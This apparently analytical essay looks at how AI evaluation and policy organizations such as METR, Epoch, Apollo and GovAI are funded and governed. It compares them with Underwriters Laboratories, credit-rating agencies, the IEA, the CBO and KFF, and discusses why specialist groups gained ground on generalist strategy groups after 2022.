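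Insurers were good early backers because they could lose money either by paying for fires when a test was too lenient or by turning away safe business when it was too strict.

Today manufacturers pay UL to test their products and monitor production, and they may use its label if the products comply. Apollo also charges the companies whose models it tests, but an AI company can do without Apollo far more easily than a manufacturer can do without UL. *Setting Safety Standards* (Cheit 1990) found that many local building codes incorporated UL's standards and that large retailers such as J. C. Penney wrote private safety standards into their purchase orders. People in the trade said that nobody could market an electric appliance in the United States without a UL listing. UL therefore has a dependable supply of products to test, even though participation is nominally voluntary.

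UL had to defend this system between 1968 and 1970, when a presidential commission held 22 days of hearings on product safety. According to *Governing Safety*, a paper on the commission, many of the hearings were about what companies and nonprofits were doing to keep products safe without federal intervention. Congress soon created a federal regulator, the Consumer Product Safety Commission, but it didn't replace UL. By Cheit's count, the agency had adopted about a dozen product standards since 1973, and courts struck down several of them, while UL had more than 500 in force.

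Cheit also compared public and private safety standards in four case studies. The public standards were often stricter, though some private ones were surprisingly strict too. The larger difference was that private bodies tended to act early and keep revising, while government agencies tended to write one rule after a disaster and leave it alone. This is a point in favor of private testers in AI, where METR had to revise its time-horizon tests within about a year.

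Credit-rating agencies show how badly things can turn out when the seller pays for the rating. John Moody sold his ratings to investors, but the Mercatus Center notes that in the early 1970s the agencies switched to charging bond issuers. Financial History (2015) explains that investors had been a poor source of income because those who hadn't paid for the ratings could get them from those who had. AI evaluators have the same difficulty, since anyone can read a published assessment without paying.

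In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission created a category of recognized credit rating agencies whose ratings counted for regulatory purposes. Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch got this status immediately. Over the next 25 years the commission recognized only four more firms and never set out its criteria. By the end of 2000, mergers had reduced the group to the original three. Issuers could shop among them for the best rating. The agencies gave their highest ratings to very risky securities made of bundled mortgages, and the collapse of the housing market in 2007 exposed the error.

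Payment by issuers may not fully explain why the mortgage ratings failed. The economist White told the US Senate in 2009 that the rating agencies had switched to charging issuers in the early 1970s, more than three decades before the ratings failed. Regulators had also made banks and other institutions rely on these few agencies, so the agencies' mistakes spread through the financial system.

The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, goes further and defends the issuer-pays model. It found that better-rated securities defaulted less often over ten years, even in the mortgage markets at the center of the crisis. But this shows only that the agencies ranked the securities in roughly the right order. An agency that graded every bond two steps too high would still rank them perfectly. Apollo's comparisons of new models with earlier ones have the same limitation.

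UL and the rating agencies both take money from the companies they judge, so that doesn't explain why their records differ. The most important difference is probably how quickly errors are discovered. When a faulty toaster causes a fire, an insurer can trace the cause, and the next batch can be made safer. Bad mortgage ratings looked sound while house prices rose, then failed together. Tests for catastrophic AI risk are closer to the ratings in this respect, since years without a disaster would be little evidence that the tests work.

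The best evidence on how to pay auditors comes from environmental auditing. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on third-party AI audits, cites a two-year randomized trial in which auditors were more accurate when the government paid them from a common pool than when the audited firm paid them. AI companies could pay into such a pool without choosing their evaluators. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that insurers could pay, as they originally did for UL, or that business customers could in high-stakes industries. They don't recommend any one model because there is still little evidence on how well the alternatives work.

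Changing who pays wouldn't remove every conflict of interest. Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before its collapse, earned $27 million from Enron for consulting and $25 million for auditing, and ended up auditing work it had helped design. METR takes no fees for its risk assessments, but it helped invent responsible scaling policies and now reviews reports that companies write under them. It could therefore be slow to conclude that the whole approach is inadequate.

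### Forecasts that anyone can check

Epoch's closest counterpart is the IEA, whose *World Energy Outlook* draws on thousands of data points from governments and on the agency's own model. The IEA has the easier job because governments routinely collect energy statistics, whereas Epoch often has to estimate figures that companies keep secret. Epoch's data is easier to obtain, though. The pv magazine USA article *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth* (2020) noted that the full outlook was expensive and only the summary was free.

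The IEA's best-known failure is on solar power. In 2000 it projected that the world would have 18 gigawatts of solar capacity by 2020, as Energy Bulletin recounts, and the world later installed about that much in a single year. The IEA kept underestimating solar growth long after the trend was clear. In *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, Koomey discusses a chart by his colleague Auke Hoekstra that compares successive outlooks with actual installations. Each year the IEA raised its starting point to match the latest installations, then projected that annual installations would stay roughly flat.

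This assumption causes large errors when an industry is growing fast. Write a for this year's installations. If they stay flat, the next ten years add 10a. If they grow by 30% a year, the next ten years add

1.3a + 1.3²a + … + 1.3¹⁰a ≈ 55a.

The flat projection would miss more than four fifths of the new capacity.

The IEA replies that it doesn't make forecasts, according to Carbon Brief's *‘Profound shifts’ underway in energy system, says IEA World Energy Outlook*. It publishes scenarios, which describe what would happen under stated assumptions. This is a reasonable defense of any one scenario, but it doesn't explain why the solar figures were too low year after year. And readers who plan power stations will use a scenario as a forecast, whatever its publisher calls it.

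Some critics suspect the IEA of bias. The German broadcaster DW reports that the 2010 outlook overestimated nuclear capacity at the end of 2017 by over 110 gigawatts. It quotes the energy economist Claudia Kemfert, who thought the IEA had probably misjudged costs for political and economic reasons. Teske's critical review of the outlooks also found that they overestimated fossil fuels, nuclear power and carbon capture while underestimating renewables. Such a consistent pattern is suspicious, although the 2010 nuclear error was partly bad luck, since the Fukushima accident happened a few months after that outlook.

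The IEA kept its authority anyway. Even Teske describes its outlook as a frequent input into policy and industry decisions. One reason may be that it got other things right. pv magazine reports that a study of every outlook from 1993 to 2022 found the projections of total energy demand largely accurate. The IEA has also changed its view of solar. Evans and Viisainen (2024) report in *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals* that the IEA's 2024 outlook projected that solar generation would quadruple by 2030 and become the world's largest source of electricity by 2033.

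Critics could document the solar error because the IEA published numbers with dates attached, year after year. METR and Epoch do the same. In 2030, anyone will be able to compare Epoch's projection of how many models exceed 10^26 FLOP with the actual number, if developers disclose enough to count them. METR and Epoch could also make the opposite mistake and overestimate growth, because a straight line on a logarithmic chart assumes that exponential growth will continue. Epoch at least says which parts of the growth in training compute it expects to run out.

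### Estimates for legislators who disagree

Congress created CBO in 1974 because it wanted an alternative to the executive branch's budget figures. The office opened in February 1975 under its first director, Alice Rivlin. CBO's *Organization and Staffing* explains that the Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate jointly appoint the director after hearing from the two budget committees. By law, they must choose without regard to party affiliation. The director serves a four-year term and can be reappointed. The director hires the staff of about 275 solely on professional competence.

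These rules make it harder for a new majority to install its own director immediately, because a four-year term outlasts the two-year Congress in which it began. They don't guarantee balance, since one party often controls both chambers. Either chamber can also remove a director by resolution, so CBO's independence also depends on legislators choosing not to interfere.

In 2017 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that a Republican health care bill would leave more than 20 million additional people without insurance. The White House attacked the office's accuracy, and some House Republicans tried to abolish the division that estimates the cost of bills, but the House rejected the proposal by a wide margin. A 1989 *Washington Post* editorial, quoted by the Peter G. Peterson Foundation, credited CBO's independence with improving budget debates during earlier standoffs. The editorial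 is weak evidence of public trust, but the House vote is better evidence because the Republican majority had just received an estimate it disliked.

CBO's legal mandate guarantees it a place in the legislative process. Committees need its estimates, and a party that damages the office will want those estimates when the other party proposes a bill. CBO also makes no policy recommendations, so a legislator can accept its numbers without supporting anyone's policies. Epoch follows a similar rule, but METR and Apollo don't, so an official who opposes mandatory outside testing has reason to discount findings from an organization that wants it.

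No AI group has a comparable place in lawmaking. Even Britain's AI Security Institute is part of a government department and depends on companies for access. A legislature could ask a nonpartisan office how many models a proposed threshold would cover, or what compliance would cost. Epoch answers some of these questions, but lawmakers don't have to consult it before a vote.

### A pollster with an endowment

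KFF began in 1948 as the Kaiser family's foundation, and Drew Altman rebuilt it in 1991 as an organization that does its own research. It is no longer connected to the health care company Kaiser Permanente. Altman (2023) calls KFF an "information organization" because it combines polling with policy research and a news service, and that range means it isn't a single-service organization.

KFF doesn't charge for its information, and it takes no money from the federal government or corporations because it studies what both do in health care. About 30% of its support comes from outside, including from the Gates Foundation, Arnold Ventures and AARP, which represents older Americans. These funders have views on health policy too, but KFF could lose any of them and still operate. KFF also names them, unlike the AI Policy Institute, whose donors are unknown.

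Other organizations would find this arrangement hard to copy. A charity that spends 4% of its endowment each year needs an endowment 25 times its annual budget. If METR had invested all $71 million in commitments it raised in 2026, it could spend about $2.8 million a year at that rate, far too little for a staff of nearly 50. A pollster is cheaper to run, so an endowment for AI polling is more realistic than one for AI testing.

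Nobody can check KFF's polls against later events the way Hoekstra checked the IEA's projections. An election poll can be compared with the vote, but a poll on whether voters support a health care bill has no later outcome to compare it with, and neither do polls on AI regulation. KFF's description of its funding shows that it has little financial reason to slant a question, but doesn't show that its questions are fair. The most useful checks are publishing the full wording and comparing the results with those of pollsters who have different sympathies. The AI Policy Institute's 2024 survey with Dean Ball included a similar check.

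### What AI testers lack

UL's standards specify exactly what a toaster must withstand. UL's engineers wrote them in-house when Cheit studied them. UL Standards & Engagement, the part of UL that now publishes them, describes an accredited process that involves experts from different industries and interests. AI testers have no such standards. According to Brundage and colleagues, they disagree about what counts as a dangerous capability and how to score a test, and they often don't state what would count as failing. Two competent evaluators could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model without either making a mistake.

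AI models are also less stable than household products. UL monitors production to check that the toasters in shops match the one it tested. An AI company can update a model during an evaluation, or switch to a weaker version without notice when its servers are busy, and outsiders have few ways to find out. Evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks with a model, and often get only days, whereas aviation certification takes months.

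A legal requirement to test would improve access, but the history of credit ratings suggests that governments should write it with some caution. Official recognition of rating agencies without published criteria mostly protected three incumbents and gave their opinions more weight without making them more accurate. Brundage and colleagues want a separate body that inspects AI auditors and can revoke their accreditation. They modeled it on the board that oversees American accounting firms, although that board has repeatedly found auditors completing checklists while missing larger problems.

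Governments could also do the most sensitive tests themselves. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examines nine auditing regimes, mostly in the United States. Public bodies did more of the work where harm to outsiders could be severe, the risks were uncertain, the information was sensitive and checking was expensive. In aviation, they help design the audits, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio device security, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies only oversee the auditors.

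On this basis, Stein and colleagues propose that public bodies run safety-critical tests that need access to a model's internal workings, and that private firms do most of the simpler tests and reviews of company governance. They estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff for this. Their study describes how these regimes divide the work but does not measure how well each one performs, so it supports the proposal only if other industries have divided the work sensibly.

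Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public oversight, partly because governments can't match industry salaries and partly because government investigations could be politically motivated. Britain's institute has hired a large technical staff anyway, which weakens the salary argument. The worry about political interference is harder to dismiss, since the institute has none of the protections Congress gave CBO's director.

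## Why specialists gained ground on generalist strategy groups

By 2026 METR's chart had reached Wall Street and the US Senate, and Britain and the European Union were paying for work by organizations that had barely existed four years earlier. These specialists do not appear to have displaced the generalist groups. Of the four best-known generalist groups, only the Future of Humanity Institute closed, and its troubles began before any of the five specialists existed.

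### What became of the generalists

| Group | What happened | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute | Closed in April 2024 | Could not hire from late 2020 |
| GovAI | Left Oxford in 2021 and kept growing | About 20 staff in early 2024, 40 at the end of 2025 |
| Rethink Priorities' AI team | Became a think tank in 2023 | About $2.6 million spent on AI in 2023 |
| Open Philanthropy's researchers | At least one now works at METR | Unknown |

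The Future of Humanity Institute attributed its end to "administrative headwinds" in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy in its closing statement. The faculty froze the institute's fundraising and hiring from 2020, then decided in late 2023 not to renew its remaining contracts. The journalist Tom Ough faulted both sides in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. The institute's staff once counted 308 emails to get one small grant into their account. But a senior researcher who resigned in 2021 wrote that the director, Nick Bostrom, had put his own research ahead of relations with the university.

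Donors were still interested and offered money to expand one of the institute's COVID-19 forecasting projects, but the university's rules made the grant too difficult to accept. Competition from specialists therefore can't explain the closure. The freeze may have helped the specialists, since anyone who might have joined the institute in 2021 or 2022 had to look elsewhere, but nobody seems to have traced where those people went.

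GovAI left Oxford because its director, Allan Dafoe, took a senior job at DeepMind and the university wouldn't let him hold both posts. It has grown quickly since then. Its expenses rose from $6.07 million in its *Annual Report 2024* (2025) to $11.9 million in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Applications for its three-month fellowships rose from 670 in 2023 to 18,000 in 2025. GovAI's 40 full-time staff, including visiting researchers, outnumbered Epoch's 21 at the end of 2025 and METR's roughly 30 in April 2026.

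Rethink Priorities converted its AI team into the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). The department that housed the team had grown from 3 people to 19 during 2022, counting temporary staff, and Rethink Priorities put 23% of that year's $11.4 million budget into AI (Rethink Priorities 2023). IAPS then received two Open Philanthropy grants totaling about $3.7 million, the second in April 2024, so the operation doesn't seem to have shrunk under its new name. Rethink Priorities has also returned to working on AI itself, and its co-founder Marcus Davis lists new initiatives on AI strategy and "AI cognition".

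Much less is known about Open Philanthropy's own researchers. Ajeya Cotra went to METR, but one prominent move doesn't show that the foundation gave up strategy research. *Open Philanthropy our progress in 2023 and plans for 2024* (albrgr, 2024) describes an expansion of the foundation's work on global catastrophic risks, but that could have meant more grants without more in-house research.

The specialists thus gained attention and became more numerous while most generalist work continued or grew.

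### Officials who needed an answer at once

Specialists most likely got the attention because they had something officials could use immediately. Britain's taskforce was preparing for a summit and needed tests, which a research agenda couldn't provide. Ben Garfinkel, who directs GovAI, wrote at the start of 2026 that decision-makers often still lacked essential information about what AI systems could do, such as whether AI was making any form of terrorism meaningfully easier.

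The generalists responded to the same demand by changing what they offered. In late 2022, Rethink Priorities' AI projects ranged from a study of how AI technologies spread to a database of policies the US government could adopt. A year later, in *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*, IAPS promised quick briefings for decision-makers' immediate needs alongside deep research. Its website now features short memos, such as one on closing gaps in US chip export controls.

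However, official demand doesn't explain how the specialists began. ARC Evals and Epoch both started before ChatGPT's release, when few officials were asking for such work. In 2024, METR still listed as an open question whether governments would want to work with outside evaluators or do audits themselves.

Generalists such as GovAI also supplied officials with answers. GovAI's *Annual Report 2023* reports that experts cited the group's research in testimony to both houses of Congress. Markus Anderljung, GovAI's director of policy and research, served as a vice-chair in drafting the EU code of practice. The code calls for independent external evaluation, which makes it one of the rules most likely to bring evaluators work.

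Geography may have mattered too. GovAI spent comparatively little time on American policymakers in 2024 and didn't hold its first Washington fellowship until October 2025. By then the AI Policy Institute had been polling American voters for more than two years, and Palisade had been briefing members of Congress. These two groups partly filled a gap GovAI had left, although IAPS already had staff in Washington.

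### What funders paid for

Donors can count tests, datasets and polls more easily than they can judge whether a strategy paper improved a decision. Rethink Priorities acknowledged in *Rethink Priorities 2022 impact, 2023 strategy, and funding* that its researchers found it hard to tell what effect they had because they were usually "a step or two removed from direct work".

*Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* (2024), written outside Open Philanthropy, supports this explanation. It classified the foundation's technical AI safety grants for the year so far and found that evaluations and benchmarks accounted for 68% of $28 million, or about $19 million. The analysis took a few hours and classified most grants by their names alone, and its author expected some errors.

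Most of the evaluation grants came from a single call for proposals on benchmarks for language models, so their share may reflect one program more than a lasting preference. Their share also rose because other technical grants fell from $62.1 million in 2022 to a projected $10.8 million in 2024. If those other grants had stayed at their 2022 level, the $19 million in evaluation grants would have been about 23% of the total.

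Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, explained that the foundation had struggled to hire technical grantmakers and, when it looked for opportunities it was missing, had found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to fund. A single call for similar proposals is a practical way for a small team to give away a lot of money.

The 68% is also the wrong measure of whether specialists gained ground on generalists. It is a share of technical grants, where evaluations compete with work such as interpretability, and it excludes the policy grants that pay for strategy research. Open Philanthropy kept supporting generalists through those policy grants. Besides its grants to IAPS, it gave GovAI $3 million for general support, according to Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies much of its money. GovAI received a further $441,613 in February 2025.

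Specialists did not find fundraising easy either. Apollo Research reported that a shortage of money in its first year kept it from making firm offers quickly or matching salary expectations, and that it lost some candidates to industry. Rethink Priorities also found it harder to raise money in 2023. Even if funders strongly preferred specialists, Apollo still had these problems.

### Neutral facts or published facts?

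Factual products may be used more widely than advice because people who disagree about policy can both use them. Epoch's data fits this explanation well. GovAI's position was more awkward in 2021, when Dafoe was about to help lead it while working for DeepMind, which Google's parent company owns. In a comment on *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*, a reader asked how such a group could study the regulation of AI companies. GovAI later published rules on conflicts of interest.

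But the five specialists weren't consistently more neutral than the generalists. The AI Policy Institute campaigned for regulation from the start, and ARC Evals' most widely adopted early product was a policy for AI companies. In the 2021 discussion, a GovAI staff member said that most of the group's policy work was cautious and that it had seldom taken a position on whether there should be more or less regulation. IAPS calls itself nonpartisan and takes no money from for-profit organizations, a stricter rule than Epoch's.

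Epoch also published nearly everything, while the generalists kept much of their work private. Rethink Priorities didn't publish much of the AI research that clients commissioned in 2022. The next year, it said that slightly more than half of all its research was unavailable to the public, because of client confidentiality or a lack of time to prepare it for publication. Journalists and legislators' assistants couldn't cite these unpublished reports.

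Epoch chose to publish openly despite objections. When it launched, a reader pointed out that The Economist had featured its data under the title "The blessings of scale", and worried that this could encourage companies to build larger models. Epoch replied that companies already had huge incentives to do so, and that people in AI safety had become too reluctant to discuss such matters openly. But it had also dropped projects or edited out information on at least three occasions.

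Apollo withheld its interpretability research for six months in case the results sped up AI progress, then found that the lack of outside feedback was a bigger drawback than it had expected. Openness probably explains more of the specialists' gains than neutrality does, at least for Epoch, but it explains less for ARC Evals, whose first tests took place under non-disclosure agreements.

### Dividing the work before the methods were ready

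One might also expect a field to specialize as it matures. Anders Sandberg, an early researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, described the institute as a greenhouse, where researchers would pick a neglected subject, show that progress was possible, attract others to it and then let it develop independently. AI Impacts, which collects expert forecasts and existed well before 2022, began there as a project by Katja Grace and colleagues. GovAI also developed inside the institute.

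More recently, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) decided to turn its work on advanced AI into an independent foundation called Arq. In *Advanced AI programme finds a new home*, CFG reasoned that a field changing so fast "warrants its own dedicated institutional home".

Two of the five specialists could use existing methods. Epoch took most of its method for estimating compute from OpenAI, and pollsters had been surveying voters long before the AI Policy Institute hired YouGov. Testing models for catastrophic risk was much less developed. In 2024 METR still called developing the science of evaluations its top priority, and Apollo spent part of its first year arguing publicly that such a science was needed.

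ARC Evals and Apollo specialized in order to invent a method, whereas in the usual story researchers perfect a technique and then set up an organization to supply it. Their founders knew which question they wanted to answer, and a small team could work on it full time without also having to write about great-power war or income inequality.

### Parents that kept the books

New organizations need bank accounts, contracts and payrolls before they have produced any work. Rethink Priorities wrote in 2022 that it still believed "good research is not enough", and it was increasingly interested in launching and supporting other people's projects. In 2023 it supported 11 outside organizations and initiatives, with associated spending of $5.1 million. That was about twice what it spent on its own AI research, although not all of the outside groups worked on AI.

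Epoch AI called Rethink Priorities' support team "a core part of our success". ARC supported METR in a similar way, and METR also benefited from the reputation of ARC's founder, whom the AI companies already knew. The case for incubation is strong because it comes from an organization that benefited, and because incubation helps explain how Epoch's seven founders built a staff of 13 within a year.

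Parent organizations also helped generalists. GovAI relied on a fiscal sponsor, Effective Ventures, until 2024, and Rethink Priorities still sponsors IAPS, according to IAPS's *Governance, history, independence, funding*. Sponsorship makes it cheaper to start either kind of organization. The AI Policy Institute and Palisade didn't grow out of any of these parent organizations, but both had founders who had already set up a company, which may have helped them just as much.

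No one has tested these explanations against one another. There are only five organizations, and ChatGPT's release, new government budgets and the freeze at Oxford all fell within about three years. The available statements come mainly from founders and funders, who know their own intentions but not necessarily why officials chose one source over another. Until someone publishes interviews with those officials, urgent demand is the most convincing explanation for the specialists' rise after 2022, and incubation best explains how Epoch and Apollo got started so quickly.

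### Suppliers to the generalists

Specialists and generalists may have competed less than it appears, because some specialists were working for the generalists. Epoch announced in 2022 that it would "support AI strategy". It planned to collaborate closely with Open Philanthropy and Rethink Priorities' AI governance team, and one of its advisers came from Open Philanthropy. A reader congratulated its founders on research that would "feed into" Rethink Priorities' work.

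Epoch and GovAI also shared people. Lennart Heim, one of Epoch's founders, was the compute specialist on GovAI's policy team, which had only three members when Anderljung introduced it in *Announcing the GovAI Policy Team*. GovAI later forecast how many models would exceed various compute thresholds by 2028, which requires the kind of data Epoch collects.

A generalist can add to a test result by estimating the risk it implies. In a December 2025 GovAI report, Luca Righetti examined what AI companies' biological tests imply about the risk of terrorism. He assumed that AI raised the share of science graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points and also helped them plan an attack. Using historical cases and expert judgment, he estimated that the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%.

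Righetti put the cost at 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. Dividing this by the increase in probability gives the average toll that his estimate assumes for one epidemic:

12,000 / (0.010 − 0.0015) ≈ 1.4 million deaths.

Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the report and arrived at similar middle estimates, but all were very uncertain. The calculation is still useful because an official can't tell from a test score alone how much a safeguard is worth. But without the test, Righetti's 10 percentage points would still be an assumption.

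This account fits Epoch best. It fits ARC Evals less well, because AI companies were the first to use its tests, and it hardly fits the AI Policy Institute or Palisade, which wanted to reach voters and officials directly.

### Five routes to a first user

| Organization | Early users | How it reached them | What it added later |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Evals, now METR | OpenAI and Anthropic | Private access to models | Advice on company policies, time horizons, company assessments |
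| Epoch | Funders, researchers and the press | A free dataset | Benchmarks, data center tracking, economic modeling |
| AI Policy Institute | Journalists | A poll and a press release | Polls of swing districts and states |
| Apollo Research | The British government | A demonstration at a summit | Policy research, monitoring software |
| Palisade Research | Probably officials and journalists | Demonstrations and briefings | A YouTube channel |

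Epoch's route depended least on anyone's permission, because Our World in Data and the OECD could use its compute data without a contract. Each use made the dataset more familiar to other people who needed figures. But Epoch had little control over how others presented its work, as the headline in The Economist showed.

Company access gave ARC Evals a rare chance to examine unreleased models, but the company was the first to see the results. METR became widely known outside the field only later, through its time-horizon chart, which it could publish on its own initiative.

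A press release was the quickest way to reach an audience. The AI Policy Institute got national coverage on the day it launched, but a reporter who used one poll had no obligation to use the next. Apollo's summit demonstration reached fewer people but led to longer-lasting work, as the British institute then hired Apollo to build tests for deception. Apollo needed good timing as well as a good experiment, since no other government was organizing an AI safety summit in 2023.

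Palisade's early audience is the hardest to establish because its best account of its briefings dates from late 2025. In a briefing, officials can ask questions and the presenter can see which arguments fail. But each briefing reaches only the people in the room, which is probably why Palisade put so much effort into the press.

### Specialists that widened

Most of the five soon expanded beyond one service. Apollo, for example, had a small governance team in its first year. It answered requests for advice from the US standards agency NIST, Singapore and a United Nations advisory body, and it met congressional staff in Washington. It also planned research on the risks of AI systems that companies use only internally, which is as much a policy question as a testing one.

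Specialists have good reasons to offer more than one service. When an evaluator finds a dangerous capability, people will soon ask what to do about it, and those who ran the test are an obvious source of advice. A single product can also become less useful, as METR's tasks and Epoch's mathematics benchmark both did when models improved. And an organization that already has access to officials or companies can offer them another service at little extra cost.

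GovAI has set up specialized teams. One studies how AI companies manage risk, and another models particular threats, including attacks on the electrical grid and new computer worms. GovAI's researchers have also produced a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests and a database of more than 200 opinion surveys, both reusable products of the kind the specialists are known for. But GovAI hasn't narrowed its range. For 2026 it planned to add military uses of AI, the automation of AI research and the effect of AI on economic growth.

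The AI Policy Institute has stayed closest to a single service. Its main product is still polling, though it now polls narrower groups of voters about newer bills.
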